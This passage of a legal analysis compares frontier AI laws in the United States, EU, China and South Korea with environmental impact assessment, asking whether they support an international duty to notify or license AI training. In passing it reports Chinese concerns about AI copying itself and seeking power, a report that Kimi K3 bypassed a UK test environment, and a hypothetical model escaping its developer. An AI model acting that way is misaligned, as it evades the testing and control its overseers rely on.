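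An auditor hired by the company checks afterwards whether it kept its commitments, whereas a licence would require a public authority to decide, before the activity began, whether the risk was acceptable. A company could pass the audit with a framework that allowed far too much risk, as long as the framework contained everything the Act requires and the company followed it. Failing the audit does not by itself stop a training run or a release, though the findings may give the Attorney General evidence for a lawsuit. The audit is therefore monitoring under Article 5 of the Prevention Articles, not authorization under Article 6.

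New York's abandoned draft shows that an audit can do more than this. It called for an independent audit of compliance in nearly the same words that the Illinois Act later used. Unlike the Illinois Act, however, the draft banned deploying a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the audit would have covered that ban. The auditor would therefore have had to consider whether the model was too dangerous to deploy, as well as whether the company had kept its promises.

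DLA Piper regards the three state laws as an emerging "de facto national standard" for transparency. Such a standard would make American practice more uniform, but would still reflect the practice of only one country. The similarity also comes largely from copying, so it is weak evidence that each legislature independently concluded that it had to act.

### The five questions

| Question | RAISE Act, December 2025 | RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
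|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty? | 10^26 operations and high computing costs, or distillation; for the ban, an unreasonable risk | 10^26 operations; for most duties, also revenue above $500 million | Very similar to New York's amended law, according to DLA Piper |
| What does it regulate? | Deployment, including the developer's own use | Companies and their disclosures; registration is also a condition for training | Companies, their disclosures and whether they follow their frameworks |
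| Does the developer need permission? | No, but some deployments were unlawful | No, but a large developer must register | No, but a large developer must hire an auditor |
| Whose harm counts? | At least 100 dead or seriously injured people, or $1 billion in damage, anywhere | More than 50 dead or seriously injured people, or more than $1 billion in damage, anywhere | Catastrophic risk, in similar terms |
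| What reason did the state give? | None in the statute | Transparency and public safety | Cooley explains the audits as a check on companies' own reports |

New York's definitions include foreign victims only because they do not mention borders. Hochul, quoted by IAPP, explained that the law created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind. She was comparing New York with California and the federal government, not describing a duty to other countries.

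## China and South Korea: approval before release and a compute threshold

In China, a company generally cannot offer a chatbot to the public until the internet regulator has accepted its filing. This is closer to licensing than any of the American or European laws, none of which makes a developer wait for an authority's permission to train a model or offer it at home. South Korea does not approve models, but its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, imposes safety duties above 10^26 FLOP, the same threshold as in the American laws. The two cases test whether the practice extends beyond the West, and whether a state that licenses AI does so because of the dangers the Prevention Articles address.

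### Who has to file in China

China's first filing rules, on algorithms that recommend content, have applied since March 2022. Rules on "deep synthesis", such as artificial voices and faces, followed in January 2023. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview by the law firm Han Kun, both require a provider to file its algorithm if its service has public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilization, which roughly means that it can influence what people think or get them to act together. The 2022 rules impose a notification duty, since the provider files within ten working days after launching the service.

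In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other central bodies issued interim measures on generative AI, according to *China: Generative AI Measures Finalized* (Library of Congress, 2023). Article 17 requires providers that meet the same test of public opinion and social mobilization to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translation reproduced by AGORA).

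The CAC then developed a separate filing procedure for the generative services themselves. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) explains in *外资企业大模型落地中国* that a company with its own model files the service, while a company whose product calls a model filed by someone else can use a simpler local registration. Siemens, for example, completed a filing for its own model in December 2025, whereas Mercedes-Benz built its Chinese in-car assistant on a ByteDance model.

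By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications had registered, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Ten months earlier the totals were 748 and 435, as MLex reported in *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The nearly 500 services that completed filing in those ten months far outnumber the world's frontier models, so most of them must be ordinary products. The rules apply to public services and have no compute threshold, so even a small public chatbot may need a filing, while a model of any size that only its developer can use does not.

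### What the security assessment examines

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, as a translator's note in *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, points out. Readers therefore cannot tell from the English term "security assessment" whether officials are worried about hacking, dangerous AI systems or prohibited speech.

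The test questions are more informative. China has a national standard for these assessments, available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*. It is based on a technical document from February 2024 that listed 31 risks in five groups. The first group was content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the socialist system or divide the country. The others covered discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for uses such as medicine. No group covered a model escaping its developer's control.

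Under that document, a provider had to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and the model had to answer at least 90% of a random sample of 1,000 acceptably. The provider also had to prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. Chinese regulators thus consider a model's behavior, which a FLOP count cannot measure, though they mostly consider what it writes.

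Incident reporting has similar priorities. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* describes a September 2025 guide on emergencies in generative AI services. The guide classes serious violations of core socialist values and large data leaks as significant incidents, which providers are to report at once if, for instance, they happen five times in 24 hours or affect more than 10,000 users. This is much faster than California's 15 days or New York's 72 hours, but these criteria would be poorly suited to detecting a biological attack.

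Article 1 of the interim measures sets broader aims, which include the healthy development of generative AI, national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens and organizations, according to another translation, Digital Policy Alert's *China*. National security could include catastrophic risks, but what the assessment tests and who has to file both suggest that the main concern in 2023 was control over information.

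### When filing amounts to permission

The interim measures call the procedure "filing" rather than "licensing", perhaps partly because Chinese law generally does not let ministries create licences through rules of this kind. In practice, the procedure works much like licensing. Products already on the market must display the model's name and its filing or registration number, so users and officials can see whether a service has gone through the procedure.

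Chinese authorities also act against companies that skip filing. According to Mondaq, a national campaign in 2025 began by targeting unfiled models and other violations at their source. In Shanghai, regulators directed 15 large platforms, including Xiaohongshu and Bilibili, to remove unfiled AI products, among other things. By June, the city's platforms had taken more than 2,700 non-compliant AI agents offline.

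Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It's also keeping it in line* (2026) cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment as saying that China's testing requirements initially delayed some models and drove some companies away from generative AI. A simple notice requirement would hardly delay a launch. Foreign developers face a higher barrier. Under Article 20 of the measures, the CAC can have services from abroad blocked if they break Chinese rules, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal consider it unrealistic for a multinational to serve the Chinese public directly with a model hosted abroad.

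The Chinese procedure therefore seems to amount to prior authorization, whatever its formal name. It is much stronger evidence of licensing than the American export letter to Anthropic because it applies to a whole industry and has operated for years. However, it gives a company permission to offer a service to people in China, while Article 6 of the Prevention Articles requires permission for the activity that endangers people in other countries.

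### Research and training without a public release

Article 2 of the measures exempts organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal concludes that the measures in principle don't cover a tool for a company's own employees. Lawyers disagree about whether they cover services sold only to other businesses.

A laboratory in Hangzhou could therefore train the largest model ever without filing under these measures, if it ran the model only internally or offered it only to people in Chile. The EU's rules have a similar gap.

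Ethics review might partly fill the Chinese gap. In August 2025 the industry ministry and other bodies published a draft on the ethics of AI research, building on existing trial rules. According to Mondaq, some kinds of research would need a second review by outside experts after passing the first. The list covers research on systems that merge humans with machines, systems that steer public opinion and highly autonomous decision-making systems. Because the review would cover the research itself, it is closer to Article 6 than the filing procedure is. But the list is based on the kind of system, so a large training run would not need a second review merely because of its size.

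### Loss of control

Chinese officials have considered catastrophic risk. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, traces the subject to a safety framework released under the CAC's guidance in September 2024. The framework did not rule out that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and seek power. An expanded version a year later described a sudden leap in intelligence and added preventing loss of control as a governance principle. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control".

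The binding rules have moved more slowly. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, includes an article that supports AI development and calls for work on ethics, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It does not create a compute threshold or a duty to report a training run. In May the CAC, the state planning commission and the industry ministry issued guidelines on AI agents, which name "operational loss of control" as a risk. Developers are to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. Officials have begun drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of agents. Brian Tse, head of the research group Concordia AI, calls the standard the first of its kind in the world in The Standard's version of the Reuters report *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

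A general AI law was also still in preparation. Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) quotes a vice-minister of justice, speaking in May, on plans for comprehensive legislation. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning commission, said the commission was speeding up legislation to supervise AI throughout a model's life, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*. Safety standards would cover development as well as operation. If they become binding, China could regulate models during development instead of waiting until their release. Wang also called AI safety a global challenge that no single country can solve, and gave this as a reason for cooperation without mentioning an existing duty.

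### Export rules for the largest models

The most specific Chinese rules on frontier models concern exports. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the draft would restrict core technology, including weights and source code, for models that were trained on "important data" and have at least 2 trillion parameters, or that rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety.

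Parameter count is a cruder measure of size than training compute because it ignores the number of training tokens. By the usual formula, a model that used all 2 trillion parameters on every token would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 830 billion tokens, far fewer than the 15 trillion in the earlier example. The ranking test, like the EU's classification, depends on how a model compares with others.

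While the ministries consider the draft, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that this requirement took effect immediately, applies to exports already under way and has no precedent in earlier revisions of the list. China therefore has a notification duty for some of the most advanced AI, but it applies to exporting the technology, not to training a model.

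The commerce ministry's reason fits the Prevention Articles surprisingly well. etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國商務部：擬禁出口AI驅動惡意代碼生成與變異技術，確保AI處於人類控制之下* (2026) reports the ministry's spokesperson as saying that technologies such as AI-driven generation of malicious code could harm national security and the common security of humanity if hostile groups obtained them. The official reasons for the American and European laws rarely mention people in other countries so directly.

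But the exceptions make it harder to see the draft mainly as protection for other countries. Open-source releases would receive licences almost automatically, even though anyone abroad can download and modify the weights. Selling foreigners access to a model through an API, which lets their software send the model requests, would not count as exporting the model's technology. In the American letter on Claude Fable 5, by contrast, access was what mattered. The imaginary laboratory in Hangzhou could thus serve its Chilean customers without triggering either the filing procedure or the export rules. ChinaTalk also points out that China has recently used the list to cover technologies that give it leverage over other countries, though a government can want both safety and leverage.

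### South Korea's threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act is closer in form to the American and European laws. Article 32 (translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*) applies to AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a threshold set by government decree. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) puts the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* mistakenly describes it in operations per second.

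The company responsible for such a system must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. These results give the government more information than the EU's short notice does, but the Act does not require the company to announce a training run beforehand or wait for the minister's approval.

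Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* explains that the draft notice on these safety duties added risk-based criteria to the compute threshold. Like the EU's rebuttable presumption, this ties the rule more closely to risk but also narrows it.

In January 2026 the South Korean government believed no model in the world met the criteria for the safety duty, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. California and New York use the same compute threshold with companies such as OpenAI in mind, so the Korean view probably depended on the additional criteria or on the lack of published compute figures. Developers have released much more capable models since January, and one of them may have qualified. But a safety duty that applied to nobody when it took effect is weak evidence of state practice.

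Officials called these duties a world first, although the EU's duties for models with systemic risk had already applied for more than five months. The business daily 이데일리 used the phrase "world's second" in the headline of its July review of the Act, *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). The review describes new amendments on public purchases of AI products and support for people who struggle with the technology. Companies were still worried about what counts as "high-impact" AI, a separate category for uses such as loan decisions.

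The penalties are very light. Fines go up to 30 million won, or about $20,300, and the government can impose them only on a company that ignores an order to correct a violation. The government also promised not to investigate or sanction companies for at least a year, and it may extend this grace period. In October, 심 (2026) reported in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* that the cloud company Amazon Web Services approved of this emphasis on guidance over punishment. Civil society groups criticized the draft decree, calling the regulation "virtually non-existent", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025).

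The Act also covers conduct abroad that affects the South Korean market. Large foreign companies need a local representative, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026) names OpenAI and Google as the two that met the criteria in January. Like the EU, South Korea is therefore partly protecting its own market from models trained abroad.

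### The United Kingdom and Japan

The United Kingdom and Japan both have public institutes for AI safety or security, but neither country appears to have had a binding notification duty for frontier models in late 2026. The British AI Security Institute relies on agreements with developers for access to models before release, but it can test openly available models without an agreement. The Straits Times reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 bypassed one of the institute's test environments in August 2026. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 asks companies to cooperate with government policy but contains no penalties.

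Both governments take the risks seriously enough to fund research on them. But they rely on cooperation, which is hard to reconcile with a specific international duty to make developers report. Either could still argue that its institute helps to meet the more general duty of due diligence.

### The five questions

| Question | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty? | A generative AI service for the public that can influence opinion or mobilize people; for exports, the technology's place on a list | 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute, together with criteria based on risk |
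| What does it regulate? | The service offered to the public; separately, exports of advanced technology | AI systems throughout their life |
| Does the developer need permission? | In practice yes, to offer the service in China; not to train a model | No |
| Whose harm counts? | Mainly harm to the Chinese state and public; the reasons for the export draft also mention humanity | Mainly harm to people in South Korea |
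| What reason did the state give? | Healthy development of AI, national security and the public interest; for exports, also human control | Growth of the AI industry, with basic safeguards |

China's rules are better evidence that a major AI power is willing to make companies wait for approval, while South Korea's are better evidence that a state outside the West associates large amounts of training compute with danger. Neither country requires companies to get approval for large training runs on the grounds that they might harm other countries.

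A South Korean deputy minister, Kim Kyeong-man, told The Korea Herald that his government was starting from "the most basic level of global consensus". This suggests that officials were paying attention to other countries' policies, but it does not show that they believed they had a legal duty to regulate.

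## Environmental impact assessment: national laws that became an international duty

Governments also copied one another's rules on environmental impact assessment, which means studying a project's likely effects on the environment before deciding whether to go ahead. The United States introduced the procedure for domestic reasons, and about forty years later the International Court of Justice described it as a requirement of international law. It is the best-known example of a domestic procedure becoming an international duty, although lawyers still disagree about how much the domestic laws contributed.

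### From one statute to more than 80 countries

The US Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act in December 1969, and President Richard Nixon signed it on 1 January 1970. The Act requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement of the expected effects and the alternatives before any major federal action that would significantly affect the environment. Issuing a permit can count as a federal action, so some private projects need a statement too. An agency that has written a proper statement may still approve a harmful project. Congress also encouraged international cooperation on the environment in the Act, but it did not present the statement as a duty owed to other countries.

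The International Law Commission traced the spread of environmental impact assessment in its commentary on Article 7 of the Prevention Articles. Canada and Europe followed the United States, mostly through guidelines. In 1985 the European Community, the predecessor of the EU, adopted a directive setting minimum requirements for its ten member states. A 1995 study found legislation of some kind in about 70 developing countries, and others were drafting it. Including North America and Western Europe, the practice had spread to more than 80 countries within about 25 years.

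The ILC wrote that states had come to require assessments to find out whether an activity could cause significant harm across a border. The national laws it surveyed in support were impressive as state practice but revealed little about motives, and the ILC did not show that the legislatures had foreign victims in mind.

### Treaties and declarations

The International Law Commission lists agreements in which states promised each other environmental assessments, including a regional convention on marine pollution concluded in Kuwait in 1978 and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982. Both are older than the European directive, so the domestic and international rules developed at the same time.

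The 1992 Rio Declaration, adopted at the UN Conference on Environment and Development, made the idea global. Principle 17 calls for states to assess proposed activities that are likely to have a significant adverse impact on the environment and that need a national authority's decision. It describes assessment as "a national instrument" and does not mention borders. But Principle 2 makes states responsible for ensuring that activities under their control do not damage the environment of other states, and Principle 19 requires them to notify and consult potentially affected states early. Together, the three principles come close to a duty to assess harm abroad, though the declaration is not binding.

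The Espoo Convention, adopted in Finland in February 1991, had already put such a duty into a treaty. It lists activities that may need an assessment, including oil refineries, thermal power stations and plants that produce enriched nuclear fuel. The government must notify a potentially affected neighbour before the assessment so that the neighbour can take part. The assessment documents must contain nine items, including a description of alternatives (among them not building at all), the gaps in knowledge and a summary for non-specialists. However, the convention is limited as evidence of worldwide custom because, as Donoghue (2015) pointed out in *Separate Opinion of Judge Donoghue*, it was still largely a treaty among European states and Canada, although states from other regions could by then join.

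Article 7 of the Prevention Articles was meant for all states. Pemmaraju recounts that the 1994 drafts already contained a duty to assess risk. The final article is much less detailed than the Espoo Convention, but it requires the assessment to evaluate the possible effects on people, property and the environment in other states. A government does not have to order an assessment for every activity on its territory. The International Law Commission suggests some signs that one may be necessary, such as a factory's energy source, its distance from the border and the presence of substances that treaties list as dangerous.

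### Pulp Mills

In 2005 Uruguay authorized one of the largest pulp mills in the world on the river that forms its border with Argentina. Argentina strenuously objected, but the mill began operating in November 2007 (Payne, 2010, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*). Argentina sued under a 1975 treaty on the river. Article 41 of the treaty, which the International Court of Justice (2010) quoted in full, obliges both countries to prevent pollution through appropriate rules and measures but does not mention impact assessment.

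In *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice nevertheless found a duty of assessment in Article 41. Both governments agreed that an assessment was necessary. The court held that Article 41 had to be interpreted in line with a practice that had "gained so much acceptance among States" that it might now be a requirement of general international law, in the wording reproduced by the Climate Litigation Database. The requirement applies where a proposed industrial activity may have a significant adverse impact across a border, in particular on a shared resource. The court also reasoned that a state planning works liable to affect the river could not have exercised due diligence without assessing them.

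The court left each state to determine the specific content of the assessment, either in its legislation or when authorizing the project. The state had to take account of the project's nature and size, its likely impact and the need for due diligence. But the court required the state to complete the assessment before the project begins and to keep monitoring the effects afterwards where necessary.

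The court did not cite any country's legislation or any government's statement about its legal obligations in the passage announcing the requirement. Two years later, it examined such evidence at length in the immunity case between Germany and Italy. The difference is partly understandable, because in Pulp Mills the court was interpreting a treaty and the parties agreed on the requirement. Uruguay also did not lose on that point. According to the International Court of Justice's press release, *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), Uruguay had breached its procedural duties to cooperate with Argentina during planning, but not its substantive duties to protect the environment.

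Lawyers quickly treated the statement as a ruling on custom. McIntyre, in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*, reads it as making assessment an essential requirement of customary international law. In February 2011, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea took the same view in an advisory opinion, calling assessment a "general obligation under customary international law" (cited in Dugard (2015), *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Dugard*).

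### Costa Rica and Nicaragua

The next dispute concerned the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua but runs along part of the Costa Rican border. Costa Rica complained that Nicaragua was dredging the river, and Nicaragua complained that Costa Rica was building a road beside it. Each accused the other of failing to assess its project. In the International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 16 December 2015* (2015), which decided both cases, the judges noted that the parties "broadly agree" that the duty exists. For its basis they relied on Pulp Mills, and they extended it from industrial activities to any proposed activity that may have a significant adverse impact across a border. They also set out what a state has to do, in order:

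1. Before starting an activity that could harm another state's environment, it must find out whether there is a risk of significant harm.
2. If there is, it must carry out an impact assessment before work begins.
3. If the assessment confirms the risk, it must notify and consult the other state in good faith, where this is necessary to decide how to prevent or reduce the harm.

Nicaragua did not have to go beyond the first step and carry out an environmental impact assessment, because its planned dredging carried no risk of significant harm across the border. Its 2006 study had predicted no significant effect on the flow of the Colorado River in Costa Rica, and experts for both countries later confirmed this.

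The road, by contrast, followed the river for 108 of its nearly 160 kilometres. About half of that stretch was within 100 metres of the bank, and parts were within five. Almost a quarter of the road was to cross land that had been forest. Rain, hurricanes or earthquakes could send soil into the river, and protected wetlands lay nearby. Costa Rica claimed to have made a preliminary assessment but produced no evidence of it. Its later studies mostly described damage that construction had already caused, and one came about three years after the work began.

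Costa Rica also argued that an emergency exempted the road from assessment under Costa Rican law. The International Court of Justice replied that domestic law may determine what an assessment contains, but not whether international law requires one. Now that assessment is an international duty, a government cannot escape it by writing an exception into its own law. The judges did not decide whether international law itself has an emergency exception, because they found no emergency that justified building the road without an assessment.

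The court unanimously found that Costa Rica had violated the duty, according to the International Court of Justice's *Summaries of Judgments, Advisory Opinions and Orders*. Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused it significant harm, but Costa Rica had failed to assess the risk in time, and that failure was the breach.

Some judges thought the court had left too much open. Judge Bhandari, in an opinion published with the judgment (International Court of Justice, 2015), wanted clearer guidance for states planning large public works. Dugard thought that domestic law could determine who carries out an assessment, in what format and by when, but that a study that ignored harm to other countries would not be an impact assessment.

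### Did the court prove the custom?

The court did not demonstrate general practice and acceptance as law separately in either judgment. In *Pulp Mills*, Judge Cançado Trindade complained of a related omission, writing that the court examined the mill's discharges with diligence and zeal but mentioned general principles of law only in passing, "without elaboration".

In 2015, the American judge Joan Donoghue was "not confident" that practice and acceptance as law would support a specific rule on impact assessment in addition to the general duty of due diligence. She thought a court that had not considered such evidence was not in a position to formulate specific rules.

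Donoghue had stronger objections to the rules on notification and consultation. The parties had offered no direct evidence of what states do, only treaties, declarations and decisions by courts and tribunals. Since each accused the other of breaking these rules, neither had a reason to look for state practice that contradicted them. The same could be said of impact assessment, on which the parties also agreed. She added that the court was badly placed to do the research itself. To understand American law on assessing harm abroad, for example, it would have had to study legislation, extensive regulations, judicial decisions and statements by several parts of the executive branch.

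She also warned against relying too heavily on the Prevention Articles or the Espoo Convention. A wider group of states had addressed notification in more general terms in the Rio Declaration. The texts also differ on timing, since notification comes after the assessment under the court's third step and Article 8 of the Prevention Articles, but before it under the Espoo Convention. The order mattered in the San Juan dispute because only Nicaragua could take samples from the river or allow Costa Rica to take them. Costa Rica could hardly have assessed the effect of its road on the river without asking Nicaragua first.

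The main reply to this criticism is that the duty follows from an older custom, so it does not need to be a separate one. The court held in Corfu Channel (1949) that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. In Pulp Mills it derived from this a duty to use all available means to prevent activities on a state's territory from causing significant damage to another state's environment. A government that never asked whether a project was dangerous cannot claim to have used all available means. Donoghue accepted this argument, writing that a state would be "hard pressed to explain" going ahead with a risky project without assessing it first, and she voted with the others against Costa Rica.

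If the duty to assess environmental impact is a separate customary rule, the laws of more than 80 countries are part of the practice that created it. If the duty follows from due diligence, those laws have a smaller role. They are mainly evidence of what a careful government normally does, which makes it harder for another government to excuse doing less.

John Dugard, a judge Costa Rica had appointed for the case, argued that the duty to assess environmental impact is separate from due diligence. He considered due diligence vague and warned that if the duty came from it, a state could skip the assessment and later claim that none was necessary because no harm occurred. He believed the court had accepted such reasoning for Nicaragua's dredging. Under a separate duty, the need for an assessment would depend on the risk at the time of planning. As evidence for such a duty, Dugard cited the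 Seabed Chamber, the national laws collected by the ILC, the UN General Assembly's commendation of the Prevention Articles in 2007, several treaties, the writings of jurists, and the fact that neither government denied being bound.

One of the treaties, the Convention on Biological Diversity, is weaker evidence than it looks. The International Court of Justice held in the same judgment that the relevant article only requires states to introduce appropriate procedures and does not itself create an obligation to carry out an assessment. Donoghue's version of due diligence already addresses Dugard's reasonable worry about hindsight, since she applied the duty from the planning phase onwards and accepted that a state can breach it without causing damage.

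Donoghue's account therefore seems more convincing, and it fits the 2015 judgment, which presents the steps as part of due diligence. But the duty remains hard to deny despite her doubts about the evidence, because a government that rejected it would have to argue against two judgments and an advisory opinion. Her opinion is also limited, because she left aside ultra-hazardous activities and private activities not attributable to the state.

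### The conditions this history suggests

One example cannot establish a general test, and a rule of custom can exist before any court confirms it. Still, four developments helped to turn impact assessment from a domestic procedure into an international duty:

1. Many states adopted it, including developing countries as well as the industrial countries where it began. Their laws differed in detail, but this mattered little because the international duty had a simple core, which was to assess a risky project before starting it.
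2. States and the ILC wrote treaties, declarations and draft articles that dealt with harm abroad. Without them, the national statutes would have shown mainly that governments wanted to protect their own environment.
3. States invoked the duty against each other. Costa Rica and Nicaragua each claimed that the other was legally bound to carry out an assessment, and neither denied that the duty applied to itself. Such claims are direct evidence of acceptance as law.
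4. An international court confirmed the duty. In 2015, according to Dugard, both governments adopted the language of Pulp Mills in their pleadings, and they argued about whether their projects were risky enough to require an assessment, not about whether the duty existed.

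## What the AI laws have in common and where they differ

The AI laws could support a rule of customary international law only if they shared a simple common core, as the laws on environmental impact assessment do. The answers to the five questions for each law are below.

| Law | What triggers it? | What does it regulate? | Does the developer need permission? | Whose harm counts? | What reason did the state give? |
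|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal duty of 2023, revoked in 2025 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological data | Training runs, including planned ones; computing clusters | No | Harm to the United States | National defence |
| US federal policy, December 2026 | Cyber capability; for exports, Commerce's view of the risk | Models before release, if the developer agrees; exports | Not to train or to release at home | Harm to the United States | Innovation and national security |
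| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Models meant for the EU market, from the main training run onwards | No | Harm that affects the Union market | Internal market, health, safety and rights |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations; for most duties, also revenue above $500 million | Companies and their disclosures, including on internal use | No | Victims anywhere, without mention of foreigners | Transparency and public safety |
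| New York, RAISE Act as amended | As in California, for models with a link to New York | As in California, with a register | No, but a large developer must register | As in California | Transparency and public safety |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Very similar to New York | As in California, with an annual audit | No | Similar to California | A check on companies' own reports, according to Cooley |
| China, filing rules | A public service that can influence opinion or mobilize people | The service | In practice yes, to offer it in China | Mainly the Chinese state and public | Development, national security and the public interest |
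| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, with criteria based on risk | AI systems throughout their life | No | Mainly people in South Korea | Growth of the industry, with basic safeguards |

The laws agree more on which models to cover than on why. Apart from China's filing rules and current US federal policy, they all identify models by training compute. No government requires permission to train a model, and only the EU and, before 2025, the US federal government have required notice of a training run. The reasons given for the laws range from national defence to industrial growth, and rarely include harm to people in other countries.

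### One training run under every law

Suppose a Californian company had revenue of $2 billion in 2026 and plans its first frontier model, with 600 billion parameters and 80 trillion training tokens. The usual formula puts the training compute at 6 × (6 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^13), or about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP. Training starts on 1 March 2027 in a Californian data centre and runs at a steady speed for 100 days. It passes 10^25 FLOP on 4 March, when it is about 3.5% complete, and 10^26 FLOP on 4 April, when it is about 35% complete. The company intends to sell the model worldwide in the autumn.

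The company would have to notify the European Commission first. On the Commission's reading of the AI Act, the company must estimate the run's total training compute before the main run starts and send its notice within two weeks of the estimate. If it finishes the estimate on 1 February and plans to start training on 1 March, the notice is due by 15 February. From 1 March it must also assess and mitigate systemic risks. If the company had no plans to sell in Europe, it would have no obligations to the Commission.

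California's duties also start with the training run, but the company doesn't have to announce it. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer is someone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power. The company therefore qualifies on 1 March, before it has used significant compute. Its revenue makes it a large developer, so it must have a published safety framework. The state's emergency office would probably first hear of the model in a quarterly summary of risks from internal use, perhaps in the summer. The public report on the model is due by the day of release, and giving outside testers access beforehand does not count as a release.

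The date on which the run crosses 10^26 operations could still affect whether an incident must be reported. SB 53 requires reports on incidents involving a developer's "frontier models", defined as those that were "trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If an unfinished version escaped the company's control on 20 March and injured someone, it would have been trained with only about 5.5 × 10^25. Read literally, the Act would encourage a report but not require one. A court might well reject that reading, since the definition of a developer counts compute that the company intends to use. The New York State Senate's bill text for the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same wording, so New York has the same problem.

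In New York, the company must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates the model there, even in part. If a team in Manhattan helps with the training, the statement is due before 1 March. If all the work happens in California, the statement isn't due until the company offers the model in New York. The statement lists owners and contacts but not training runs. Illinois has very similar reporting duties, and the first audit there would come no earlier than January 2028, months after the model went on sale.

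The federal government would have no right to be told about the run, though it might test the model before release if the company agreed. Under the rule Commerce proposed in 2024, the company would have reported a run planned for March in its January 2027 notice, so Washington would have learned of the run even before Brussels under the revoked duty. South Korea's minister would receive the results of the company's safety work if the model entered the Korean market and met the additional criteria. China would not ask about the training but would expect a filing before the company offered a chatbot to the Chinese public.

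Nobody could refuse the company permission to train. New York's register gives officials no clear power to do so, and the European Commission could at most try to stop a run whose risk it considered unacceptable. China could keep the finished product off its market and the US Commerce Department could demand an export licence, but both powers concern where the model goes after training.

The Commission would know about a large Californian training run before California or Washington did. The notice would come from the company, as a condition of selling in Europe, rather than from the United States as a warning of danger. Mexico and Canada would receive no warning under any of these laws. They might later find the model on the list the Commission has to publish, but that would hardly help them prepare for an accident during training.

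### Do the laws treat training as hazardous?

The compute thresholds give some support to the view that these laws treat frontier AI as a hazardous activity. Rules on chemical plants often apply above a certain quantity of a dangerous substance, because quantity is a rough measure of danger. Compute could serve the same purpose. An ordinary consumer law would be unlikely to measure it, because customers have little reason to care how much compute went into a chatbot. California also tries to let developers know early whether they are covered. According to AGORA's text, when the state's technology department recommends new definitions, it must consider whether a developer can tell before training begins that the Act will apply.

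The rules on internal use are better evidence. A company that uses a model only internally has no customers for the law to protect, yet California and New York still require summaries of the catastrophic risks. Their legislatures must have thought that a model could harm outsiders before anyone sold it. The EU's duty to assess risks, which applies from the start of the main training run, likewise makes most sense if a model can cause harm before release.

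The language is also unusually grim for disclosure laws. The American state laws refer to more than 50 deaths and to models that evade control. According to SB 53's findings, advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks from both malfunctions and malicious use unless companies develop them with "careful diligence and reasonable precaution". The findings thus attribute part of the danger to how a company builds a model, as well as to how criminals later use it.

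No government, however, has required a permit to train a model. New York already licenses other work, such as cutting hair, so its legislature knows how to write such a rule. A state may recognize a hazard and still do too little about it, but then there has to be evidence of that recognition elsewhere in the law, and the triggers mostly suggest something other than recognition of a hazard.

The EU's notice depends on whether the company plans to sell in Europe, most duties in the American states depend on last year's revenue, and China's filing depends on an offer to the public. The New York State Senate's text also exempts accredited universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. American universities need a federal licence even for a small research reactor. New York's legislators would have had no reason to let a university do a large training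 run without reporting it if they had seen the run as a similar hazard.

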